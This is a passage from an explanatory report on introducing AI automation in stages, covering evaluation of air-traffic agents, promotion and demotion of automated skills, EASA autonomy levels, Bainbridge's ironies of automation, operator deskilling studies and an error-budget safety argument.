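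The new method released an average of 2.5 percent of answers with 1,000 evaluations and 24 percent with 5,000. These averages cover 30 repetitions at each size, and in nearly all of them the program either approved a rule that released 25 percent of answers or approved nothing. The average rose mainly because the program approved the rule more often, in 3 repetitions with 1,000 evaluations and 29 with 5,000, and not because it extended automation gradually. On the 1,000 test questions, the rule released 250 answers, 3 of them wrong.

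The rule was already safe, and the extra evaluations only provided enough evidence to approve it. They were needed partly because the rule required a perfect score, and judging by the release rates, only about an eighth of the experts' judgements were of answers that got one. On a harder set of questions, the method approved nothing at the 5 percent limit even after 800 evaluations, although the same rule had an error rate of about 1.5 percent.

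Cho and Sun took the "expert" judgements from the benchmark's answer key and an improved grading program, with corrections by an AI coding assistant and a researcher. They also removed 377 questions whose answers they could not establish reliably. No working financial experts took part. Real experts would disagree more often, and a company would have to pay them. If judging an answer takes as long as answering the question, and the pilot uses old questions, a company that needs 5,000 judgements to automate a quarter of its work recovers the time spent on judging after 20,000 new questions.

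The guarantee covers the average released answer, which isn't enough for staged introduction. If a rare group makes up 5 percent of released answers and 40 percent of its answers are wrong, it adds only 2 percentage points to the overall error rate. An organisation that wants a guarantee for each group has to run a separate pilot for each. The guarantee also assumes that the generator, the verifier and the mix of tasks stay the same, so the organisation has to repeat the pilots after a model update.

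### Examining AI agents like trainee controllers

A count of failures leaves out most of what happens in each case. An instructor who watches a trainee air traffic controller for half an hour may see no failures and still conclude that the trainee was lucky. Project Bluebird has adapted this kind of assessment by instructors for AI agents. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing*, published in January 2026, describes trials held in January and August 2025.

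The researchers based the examination on NATS's five-month basic course for new trainees. The course content follows requirements from the British regulator, and trainees control traffic in a fictional piece of airspace called Medway. The agents could practise on about 30 exercises, but their developers held back the three 30-minute exam exercises. College instructors watched each run, graded the agent on a four-point scale and wrote a report explaining their reasons. A certified assessor then read all the reports and decided whether each competency was satisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

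The examination covered four of the six competencies on the human course. It left out human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake. It also left out communication, because the agents send instructions through software. Neither of the two agents, Hawk and Falcon, learned its behaviour from data. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for the best set of flight paths.

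| Agent and trial | Competencies judged satisfactory | Competencies judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Neither agent passed. According to the assessors' comments, both agents kept the aircraft far enough apart, so a test that counted only losses of separation would have given them a perfect score. The assessors marked them down on safety because controllers have to *ensure* separation by giving instructions that stay safe if the wind changes or a pilot responds slowly. They noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation by Hawk. Such faults are much more common than collisions, so an examiner can find them in a few hours of traffic.

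The developers also used the reports to decide what to change. After the first round, the assessor wrote that Hawk's plans seemed short-term, so the developers changed its rules to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. By August its planning was satisfactory. If both rounds used the same three exercises, as seems likely, some of the improvement may be specific to those exercises.

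Instructors agreed with each other reasonably well. At least seven of them independently scored each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The average correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement, and instructors were about as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring people. That is good enough to identify a weak candidate, but instructors may still disagree about a borderline one.

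Even a pass would not have shown that an agent was ready for real traffic. Three half-hour exercises can't establish a low error rate, and the basic course is only the first stage of a human controller's training. The examination also graded each agent on the whole job, whereas staged introduction would require the instructors to assess one type of decision in one group of situations, with a person doing the rest.

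### Promotion by people, demotion by rule

Workflows also need a way to withdraw automation. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose a scheme in which an agent gains authority over one skill at a time and can lose it automatically. They work at the company Pheo, and their examples come from professional advice and other work with text.

At first, the agent only observes people at work and produces nothing. Once a person authorises it, it writes drafts in isolation, and a supervisor reviews all of them. At the next level, its outputs take effect if a person approves them, and at the last it acts alone under monitoring. To move up from the drafting stage or the one after it, a skill has to meet these conditions:

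- People corrected a smaller share of its latest batch of outputs than of the batch three earlier.
- This share is also below a fixed limit.
- If the organisation has a validated scoring program, enough of the outputs reach the required score.
- A person explicitly authorises the promotion, and the system records this.

The system moves a skill down without authorisation when the share of corrected outputs rises above another limit, or when the skill's cases look too unfamiliar. The skill then has to meet all the conditions again to move back up. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, because an unnecessary demotion mostly wastes the operator's time, while a premature promotion may harm someone.

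Under the first condition, a skill that was perfect from the start could never move up, because if people corrected nothing in either batch, the share corrected has not fallen. Weber and Taneja acknowledge a more serious weakness in the second condition, which is that people may make few corrections because they have stopped checking carefully rather than because the outputs are good. Weber and Taneja recommend testing reviewers from time to time with planted cases.

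An automatic rule also has to distinguish a real decline from bad luck. Suppose a skill normally has a 1 percent error rate and the system demotes it after three or more errors in a batch of 100. Even if the skill hasn't declined, the system will demote it in about 8 percent of batches. If the error rate triples to 3 percent, the system will detect this in only 58 percent of batches. Larger batches make the rule more accurate but take longer to fill, especially for a skill that acts alone, because people no longer check every output. If they review a random 5 percent, it takes about 2,000 cases to fill a batch of 100. A single error that could kill someone should be enough to suspend the function while people investigate.

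How much automation to withdraw depends on the cause of the problem. T-Tech can return a single topic to copilot mode, but a fault in a landing-time predictor shared by the alerts, proposals and commands would mean withdrawing all three.

Weber and Taneja ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, in which one language model wrote answers and another scored them from 0 to 1. Turning a professional's materials into explicit guidance on method and style raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.96. The score fell to 0.93 when the topic changed, and switching to a different way of generating answers restored it. This suggests that monitoring can detect a decline and prompt a remedy, but the scores came from a model and the pilot had no measure of statistical uncertainty. The pilot also did not test their rules for promotion and demotion, so it is unknown whether skills promoted under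 them would stay reliable.

### Capability and permission

Evidence that a system can do a task does not settle whether it should. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare this to employees needing approval for tasks they could easily do alone. At the oil company ExxonMobil, they developed two scales with five levels each. One covers what an AI system is able to do, from recognising patterns to running an operation independently. The other covers what the company allows it to do, from carrying out single tasks on request to making decisions within policies that people set beforehand.

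Capability sets the upper limit on the level of permission. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at a given level is acceptable, and if it isn't, they consider a lower level. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the developers have to redesign the system.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that ExxonMobil deliberately holds one level below their capability. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could carry out a whole repair by itself, but a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data, so a person supervises and approves the important steps. The second helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks, but the company only lets it give advice, because nobody can independently check its conclusions against known answers and a crew can't undo the mistake of installing the wrong equipment in a well.

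These examples suggest that permission should depend heavily on whether people can check and reverse an action. The company can also lower a system's permission when conditions change, without claiming that the system has become less capable. But the capability scale classifies kinds of ability, such as planning, and doesn't measure how often the system is right. Two systems at the same level could have error rates of 1 and 20 percent, so the risk review still needs evidence from tests and pilots. Zheng and colleagues give no performance figures for either system.

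### European aviation rules

In aviation, a regulator also helps decide what a system may do. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by its relationship to the person using it. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists four levels. The arrival control examples in the table are illustrative and do not come from EASA.

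| Level | What the AI does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sorts old traffic records |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Proposes a speed change |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Sends the speed change while the controller oversees it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Spaces the aircraft without a controller present |

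Moving from suggestion to action therefore means moving from Level 1 to Level 2. According to the Eurocontrol paper *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), EASA's guidance divides each of the top three levels in two. At Level 2A the system completes tasks that the operator asks for, while at 2B it can also take the initiative and negotiate with the operator. A person can still intervene at 3A but not at 3B.

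EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. It expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that this proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The public could comment until March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

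EASA's work on Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its latest concept paper on AI and invited comments until 12 August. The draft covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning for the first time. It is technical guidance meant to inform later rules.

EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and how much people rely on the system. For tools used by approved organisations, it suggests that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. If people use the output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should have to qualify to a standard that matches the risk. A landing-time predictor could therefore need much stronger evidence once controllers stop checking it, even if the software stays the same.

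The September paper also advises authorities to ask whether tests cover abnormal and extreme conditions as well as normal ones, and how the organisation will detect a decline in performance after deployment. It warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. It does not specify how many cases without a failure would be enough.

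## What partial automation does to the operator

A system that takes over the simple cases changes the operator's job even if it never makes a mistake. In an invented example, an operator handles 70 simple cases and 30 hard ones a day. They get 1 percent of the simple cases and 10 percent of the hard ones wrong, so their overall error rate is 3.7 percent. Once the system handles the simple cases, the operator's error rate rises to 10 percent, although they are working as well as before. To find out whether an operator has got worse, an employer has to compare their results on similar cases.

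The operator also has 140 minutes free. If the employer fills this time with more hard cases, the operator handles 44 of them a day instead of 30, with no easy ones in between.

The operator may also do worse on each hard case than before. A deferred case can arrive halfway through, so the operator hasn't seen how it developed. They also handle fewer simple cases, which gives them less practice at the skills that hard cases share with simple ones. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

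### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who think of people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little help in doing them. The operator also has the new duties of checking that the automation is working and taking over when it isn't.

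Monitoring an automatic controller and taking over from it are both harder than they look. A company installs the controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. A takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but has had little recent practice. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems, in which operators rarely have to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training.

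*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on earlier studies and reports no new experiment. It applies most directly to someone who watches a machine all day, whereas introducing AI in stages often leaves operators with cases to handle themselves. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, separates four problems that Bainbridge's work raises for AI: poor vigilance, difficulty in taking over, loss of skill and excessive trust. How serious each is depends on how the operator and the system share the work.

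| Effect | The system defers whole cases | The operator monitors a system that acts |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses of vigilance | Minor for deferred cases, because the system calls the operator | Serious, because errors are rare and may come without an alert |
| Loss of awareness | Affects cases that the operator receives partway through | Affects everything the system is handling |
| Loss of skill | Mainly affects skills that the operator used in simple cases | Can affect the whole job |
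| Over-reliance | The operator assumes that the cases the system keeps are safe | The operator accepts wrong actions |

Some jobs combine both arrangements. In the Maastricht experiments, controllers handled their own flights but were still responsible for the computer's.

### Lapses of vigilance

Suppose a system handles 700 arrivals a month and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000. An error occurs about every six weeks. If ten controllers share the monitoring equally, each of them is on duty for an error about once every 14 months.

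People are bad at this kind of watching. Bainbridge cites experiments by Mackworth, published in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The work is also unpleasant. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

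An alarm can spare the operator from having to watch for a rare event. Bainbridge thought alarms essential but asked who would notice when the alarm system itself failed. Deferring a case to the operator works like an alarm and has the same weakness. If a system is wrongly confident in conditions it has not learned, it keeps the case and nothing prompts the operator to look.

Another remedy is to leave part of each case to the operator. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) used simulated flights in which a computer found and identified targets. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when they made the final decision to release a weapon than when the computer did everything. This supports designs like T-Tech's copilot mode, in which the operator approves each message, although a pilot deciding whether to fire probably pays more attention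 than someone approving their hundredth message of the day.

Results from driving are less consistent. According to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when partial automation was on. Some found that it worsened drivers' mental workload, while others found a workload similar to that of manual driving.

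Employers could also plant errors to keep operators alert, as Weber and Taneja recommend for reviewers. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the number of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. Telling operators afterwards which errors were planted might reduce this loss of trust. Extra checking can also make overall performance worse. This happened in a study by Ephrath that Bainbridge describes, where operators with computer assistance still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer too.

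### Loss of awareness

According to Bainbridge, an operator who controls a plant by hand remembers the latest readings and has also worked out what the plant is likely to do next and how to respond. Working this out takes time, so operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. An operator who has to take over immediately must act on very little information.

Researchers call this being *out of the loop*. The National Academies attribute it to poor monitoring, poor feedback from the system and people being less involved in the work. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments and concluded that more automation improves performance while it works, but makes people more dependent on it, so they may do worse when it fails.

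According to the National Academies, an intermediate level of automation leaves people better informed than full automation does, but generally doesn't overcome the problem. They expect the most difficulty when a system performs an entire function, from gathering information to acting, and the least when it only helps people understand the situation. On this view, a display of landing times is a safer first step than a system that spaces aircraft by itself, even if that system runs only on calm days.

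Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from experiments. Their objection is a good reason to test each workplace separately, but it isn't evidence that operators in complex workplaces are any better at taking over from the automation.

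### A late takeover at an air separation plant

An accident at a Chinese plant shows how a takeover can go wrong. The plant, which supplies a steelworks in Nanjing, cools air to separate it into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. When the steelworks' oxygen demand changes, an operator may have to make 80 to 100 adjustments in 20 minutes, so the plant uses an automatic controller. *Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened after an engineer recalibrated a sensor and left it reading about 2.6 percent too low.

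The controller acted on the false readings and began to upset the process. The operators didn't recognise that its actions were abnormal and left it running until an alarm sounded. They then adjusted the plant slowly and inefficiently by hand, and a minor blockage became serious. The accident lasted six hours and disrupted steel production. The operators had therefore failed at both duties Bainbridge describes.

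The plant's existing training simulator left out the automatic controller, and the accident showed that training without it was not enough. Yang and colleagues therefore developed an automatic instructor, which can demonstrate a task, share the controls, give advice, take over, or make deliberate mistakes for the trainee to catch. They compared it with training by the plant's chief operator, but they tested only two novices of similar ability, randomly assigning one to each kind of training.

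Both trainees took 27 tests in which they controlled the simulated plant by hand. Over the last six, the trainee with the automatic instructor averaged 91.7 points out of 100, and the one with the human instructor averaged 85.3. In three further tests, the automatic controller made wrong decisions and the trainees had to take over. Every takeover came at least 114 seconds after the controller went wrong. The trainee who had worked with the automatic instructor took over earlier each time and scored higher.

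Yang and colleagues attribute the 114-second delay to the plant, which responds so slowly that a wrong decision takes a while to show, so the figure is not a pure reaction time. The trainees also knew that they might have to intervene, which an operator on an ordinary night shift may not expect. A difference between two people could easily reflect their individual abilities rather than the training method. The instructor's deliberate mistakes were also switched off during the 27 tests, and Yang and colleagues describe no separate practice with those mistakes. They think the trainee's knowledge of how the controller normally behaved explains the better result.

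### Giving the operator time and context

An earlier warning would give operators more time to understand a case. Bainbridge points out that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late, so a warning about unusual controller actions could come sooner than one about their results. The alarm at the Nanjing plant measured the blockage itself. Yang and colleagues did not test an earlier alarm, which would probably also have raised more false alarms.

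The system could also pass along a summary with the case. A list of readings isn't enough, because operators think in predictions and plans. For an arriving aircraft, a useful summary might be that the system deferred because of a 12-knot wind, has already told the aircraft to slow down, and predicts a likely conflict in four minutes. The operator also needs to know what the system is still doing. The benefit of such a summary remains uncertain, since in 2022 the National Academies listed ways to rebuild awareness quickly as a subject still needing research.

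Some failures happen too quickly for either remedy. Bainbridge argues that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Several deferrals at once can overwhelm even a well-informed operator. If deferred cases arrive at random and the operator handles them in turn, taking exactly 4 minutes on each, the average wait depends heavily on how often cases arrive.

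| Average time between deferrals | Share of the operator's time in use | Average wait before the operator starts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20% | 30 seconds |
| 8 minutes | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 80% | 8 minutes |

In the bottom row, the operator is free a fifth of the time, yet the average case waits twice as long as it takes to handle. An aircraft that is four minutes from a conflict can't wait eight minutes for the operator. Deferrals are also likely to cluster, because a storm affects many arrivals at once. The same problem arises when one operator supervises several customer conversations.

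A limit on simultaneous deferrals only helps if the extra cases can be passed on or delayed. A control centre could call in a second controller or slow arrivals before the queue forms. Bainbridge describes a different arrangement, which Chu and Rouse tried in 1979. A computer took over decisions when one other task was waiting if the person was controlling by hand, or when three were waiting if an autopilot was on. This suits tasks the computer can do, but it may not be able to handle a case the system has deferred. People may not welcome the help either. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's 1972 observation that people were willing to leave work to a computer when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy.

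### Loss of skill

Skills fade without practice. Bainbridge describes how an experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner and be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment. Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often.

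The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

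Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations, and afterwards in 22.4 percent of 648. The drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) was statistically significant and remained so after adjustment for patients' age and sex. However, the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

The study can't show that AI caused the drop. It did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and total examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended a screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result. The centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest drops, which can happen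 by chance if their first results were unusually good.

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill after doctors used AI in colonoscopies. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured skill by counting the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

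| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they used AI. Neither group differed significantly between the first period and the last. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the drop in Poland. And three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

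Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last period, while the Polish ones were still using it on other days. Any harm may therefore disappear once doctors stop using the AI. That would not help operators in a staged introduction, who keep switching between cases with and without the system. However, neither study tested deferral, because the AI only marked growths on the screen and the doctors carried out every examination themselves. The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

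### Practice on simple cases and in simulators

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. In arrival control, a centre could give controllers a random tenth of the arrivals in calm, dry weather that the system could handle. With 700 such arrivals a month, each of ten controllers would get seven. The system's share of all arrivals would fall from 70 to 63 percent. The centre would get a regular measure of each controller's skill on similar cases, though with only seven a month, it would take a long time to detect a decline.

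The National Academies cite studies in which alternating between manual and automatic control reduced workload and improved performance, and one from 2016 in which it helped people keep their skills. It remains unclear how much manual work is enough. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors did 47 percent of their examinations without it, and their detection rate on those examinations still fell. If AI did cause the drop, regular practice alone wasn't enough to prevent it.

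Medical societies have started to recommend that clinicians maintain their skills as they adopt AI. The European Society for Organ Transplantation's *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* advises periodic "AI-off" practice, and the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* includes requirements for maintaining competence. These are expert recommendations rather than test results.

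Simulators can give operators practice with rare and dangerous cases that don't come up in real work. Airlines already use them to train pilots to handle faults. According to Bainbridge, a simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. Simulators can't cover faults that nobody has thought of, so training should also teach general ways of solving problems. Simple cases maintain routine skills, while simulators prepare operators for the cases they will receive after a deferral.

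### Over-reliance on the machine

Even an alert, informed and skilled operator can trust the system too much, which researchers call *automation bias*. The operator either accepts a wrong output or fails to act because the system hasn't raised an alert. With deferral, failing to act is the greater risk, because the operator may take the lack of an alert as a sign that all is well.

Expecting help may be enough to change how people work. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors became worse at detecting breast cancer on mammograms when they expected support from AI. In another, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on. The drop in Poland could therefore come from a habit of looking less carefully rather than a loss of ability. If so, more practice won't fix it, because the doctors can still do the task well but have stopped trying as hard.

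Telling operators to check everything doesn't fully solve the problem either, because they can't follow a computer's reasoning in real time if it considers more factors than they can and works faster. Bainbridge concludes that operators can then judge only whether the result seems acceptable. If they have to check the details, the system must use methods they can follow, at a speed they can keep up with, even if that makes it less efficient. Agent Mallard's ranked list of standard solutions would be easier to check than a neural network's output.

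An article in Communications of the ACM recommends showing users examples of wrong outputs early on and displaying how confident the system is. It also notes that people may decide differently depending on whether they see the AI's answer before or after forming their own judgement, though research on this is at an early stage. An operator who decides first has to think about the case, but this takes longer and removes much of the benefit of automation, so a company could require it for only a small random sample of cases. Earlier warnings help with awareness but may worsen over-reliance if operators learn to wait for them.

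### How new operators learn

Developers often train a system on simple cases first. Once the system takes those cases over, the next generation of human operators has to start with the hard ones. Bainbridge predicted this problem in 1983, when former manual operators were monitoring the new automated plants. They still had the skills they had learned by hand, but their successors could not be expected to have them. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* uses the term "never-skilling" for people who rely on AI before they have learned the basics.

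*Ontological deskilling* (2026) summarises the concern in medicine that trainees lose the chance to repeat a task, receive correction and consolidate what they have learned. Simple cases suit this kind of practice because they are frequent and an instructor can easily spot a mistake. A trainee who starts with the cases left after automation gets fewer attempts, and each combines several difficulties.

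Trainees seem to learn more when they make more of the decision themselves. *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* describes an experiment in which 102 people learned a quality control task with an AI system. When the system chose the answer for them, they were less motivated and less engaged, and they learned less. When it only helped them decide, they coped better after the system failed. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of two trainees in Nanjing, but the participants were learning a task, so it doesn't show that the same design would preserve an expert's skills.

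Learning with AI need not be harmful. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI detection later did better on quality measures than those who trained without it. The study used past records from only six doctors, so differences between individuals could explain the result. The inexperienced doctors in Norway found more growths while using AI, but showed no significant improvement afterwards.

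Developers can also design the assistance to teach. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, built a driving assistant that steers learners towards situations where they have the most to learn. It estimates this from the difference between how well a learner would do with help and without it:

learning value = expected score with help − expected score without help

A situation has almost no learning value if it is so easy that the learner needs no help, or so hard that help makes no difference. The assistant searches for a path that combines high learning value with good driving, and it reduces its help where the learning value is high.

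Srivastava and colleagues tested the new assistant on 60 people, mostly university students, in two simulated tasks. Half drove a racing circuit and half practised parallel parking. In each task, ten people practised with the new assistant, ten with a standard one that blended its steering with theirs, and ten alone. Everyone then drove without help. On the circuit, lap times improved about five times as much with the new assistant as with the standard one. In parking, the improvement was more than seven times that with the standard one when the car started at an unfamiliar angle. During practice on the circuit, people using the new assistant had about half as many collisions as those practising alone, but those practising alone improved their lap times more.

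The paper's title refers to reducing "skill atrophy", but the experiment measured what beginners learned within about an hour. Srivastava and colleagues leave long-term retention to future studies. Applying the method to arrival control would also require a reliable score for each situation, and good controlling is hard to score. A simpler option is to reserve some arrivals in calm, dry weather for trainees, who would make the decisions while the system checked their instructions, since people are bad at monitoring.

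## The safety argument for partial automation

Bieger and Thórisson recommended gradual introduction out of prudence and did not try to prove that it is safer. A full argument for that claim needs five premises:

1. In the situations it has learned, the system is at least as safe as the operator.
2. The system recognises all other situations and defers.
3. The operator handles the deferred cases at least as well as before.
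4. The automated cases and the deferred cases do not endanger each other.
5. The organisation can withdraw the automation if it needs to.

If the first four premises are true, total risk can't rise, and it falls wherever the system is safer than the operator. Being able to withdraw automation limits the damage if the organisation was wrong about one of the other premises, but it doesn't prevent errors in normal operation.

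None of the premises is likely to hold perfectly in practice, so it is useful to ask how badly each can fail before the benefit is gone.

### Adding up the errors

The total number of errors is

*E* = *A* × *s* + *D* × *h* + *M* + *I*

*A* is the number of cases the system has learned and handles, and *s* is its error rate on them. *D* is the number of deferred cases, and *h* is the operator's error rate on those cases after the change. *M* is the number of errors in cases that the system kept but should have deferred. *I* is the number of errors that arise because the system and the operator affect each other's cases.

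Suppose an operator handles 1,000 cases a month (the numbers are invented). They make 3.5 errors in 700 simple cases and 6.5 in 300 hard ones, or 10 in total. A system that takes over the simple cases makes 1.4 errors in them. If nothing else changes, the total falls to 7.9.

The operator's error rate on the hard cases was 2.17 percent. If it rises by about a third, to 2.87 percent, the operator makes 8.6 errors and the total is back to 10. Missed deferrals can have the same effect. If the system misclassifies 12 of the 300 hard cases as simple and gets a fifth of them wrong, it adds 2.4 errors, which erases the gain even though the system recognised 96 percent of the hard cases.

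| | System, simple cases | Operator | Missed deferrals | Interactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | – | 10.0 | – | – | 10.0 |
| Partial automation as planned | 1.4 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 7.9 |
| Operator's error rate rises to 2.87% | 1.4 | 8.6 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| System keeps 12 hard cases | 1.4 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Several smaller problems | 1.4 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

In the last row, the operator's error rate rises only to 2.5 percent, the system keeps six hard cases, and an interaction causes one error every two months. An organisation might accept any one of these problems, but together they make partial automation slightly worse than no automation.

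A rise from 2.17 to 2.87 percent would also be hard to notice. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it with a standard statistical test, the organisation would need nearly 8,000 hard cases from before the change and as many from after it. At 300 a month, that is more than two years of records on each side.

The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error in a hard case does three times as much harm as one in a simple case, an increase of about a tenth in the operator's error rate, to 2.4 percent, is enough to cancel the benefit.

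### Objections to the premises

A system can make fewer errors than the operator and still be more dangerous if its errors are more serious. The operator's 3.5 errors might all leave aircraft slightly too close together, while the system's 1.4 might include an occasional instruction that no trained person would give. Developers can reduce this risk with ordinary code that blocks any instruction that would bring aircraft too close together. This works where a program can recognise the dangerous outcome in advance, which is easier for aircraft positions than for bad advice to a customer.

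The claim that the system recognises unfamiliar situations is harder to defend, because a system can be confident in conditions it has not learned. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems can handle uncertainty that can be represented statistically, but that crises in critical infrastructure often involve uncertainty that can't. In a really new situation, a system may do nothing, fall back on a rigid routine or repeat an earlier response.

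More capable systems aren't necessarily easier to oversee. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, weaker models tend to miss files or produce unusable results, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but overlook details that only emerge from combining several sources. An operator is less likely to notice these omissions.

One reply is that a boundary declared in advance doesn't depend on the system's judgement of its own limits. Another is that people also cope badly with surprises. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress and too much information impair human decisions in a crisis. This point is fair for sudden emergencies but less convincing for small oddities, such as ice on a still morning. A controller working by hand might notice the ice, but a system without ice data could not.

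Loss of skill and slow takeovers could each make the premise about the operator false. The premise could still hold, because the operator now has 700 fewer cases and could spend the extra time on the hard ones, perhaps making fewer errors than before. But employers often buy such a system to reduce paid hours, and any hours they cut can't be spent on hard cases.

Whether the cases given to AI and those left to people endanger each other depends on the work. In customer service, one conversation rarely affects another. But Mussi, Metelli and colleagues point out in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* that on busy railway lines, a local decision to reschedule a train can affect the entire traffic flow and cause further effects later. A system could therefore make a sensible decision about an easy train and create a hard case for the dispatcher an hour later.

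These interactions may be most common halfway through a staged introduction. If the system handles a share *a* of the cases and pairs of cases interact at random, the proportion of pairs with one case on each side is

2 × *a* × (1 − *a*)

Developers can't assume that a stage is safe just because it lies between two safe ones. If cases are assigned at random, the expected share of interacting pairs split between the AI and humans is 50 percent at half coverage, 42 percent at 70 percent coverage, and 9.5 percent at 95 percent coverage. Developers can split fewer pairs by keeping cases that affect each other together, as de Rooij did with flights around Brussels.

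Withdrawing automation is itself dangerous, because the operator may get all the cases back just when something has gone wrong. An organisation can reduce this danger by withdrawing automation from one function or group of situations at a time, or by reducing the flow of work first. For example, an air traffic control centre can delay departures towards a busy airport. The flow of work can't always be reduced, though, such as when a storm damages an electricity company's network.

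### The dispute over takeovers in automated driving

Car makers have argued for years about whether a person can be the backup for a machine. The standards body SAE International ranks driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2, the driver must supervise the car constantly. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car alerts them to do so. At level 4, the car needs no driver within its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to drive in) and must reach a safe stop by itself if it can't continue.

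Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, let employees try its motorway driving system in the early 2010s. Some stopped paying attention although Google had told them to watch the road, and the project gave up on designs that rely on the driver. Mercedes-Benz, by contrast, kept the driver as a backup in Drive Pilot, a level 3 system that German regulators approved in 2021 for slow motorway traffic. The system gives the driver ten seconds to take over and stops the car if they don't respond.

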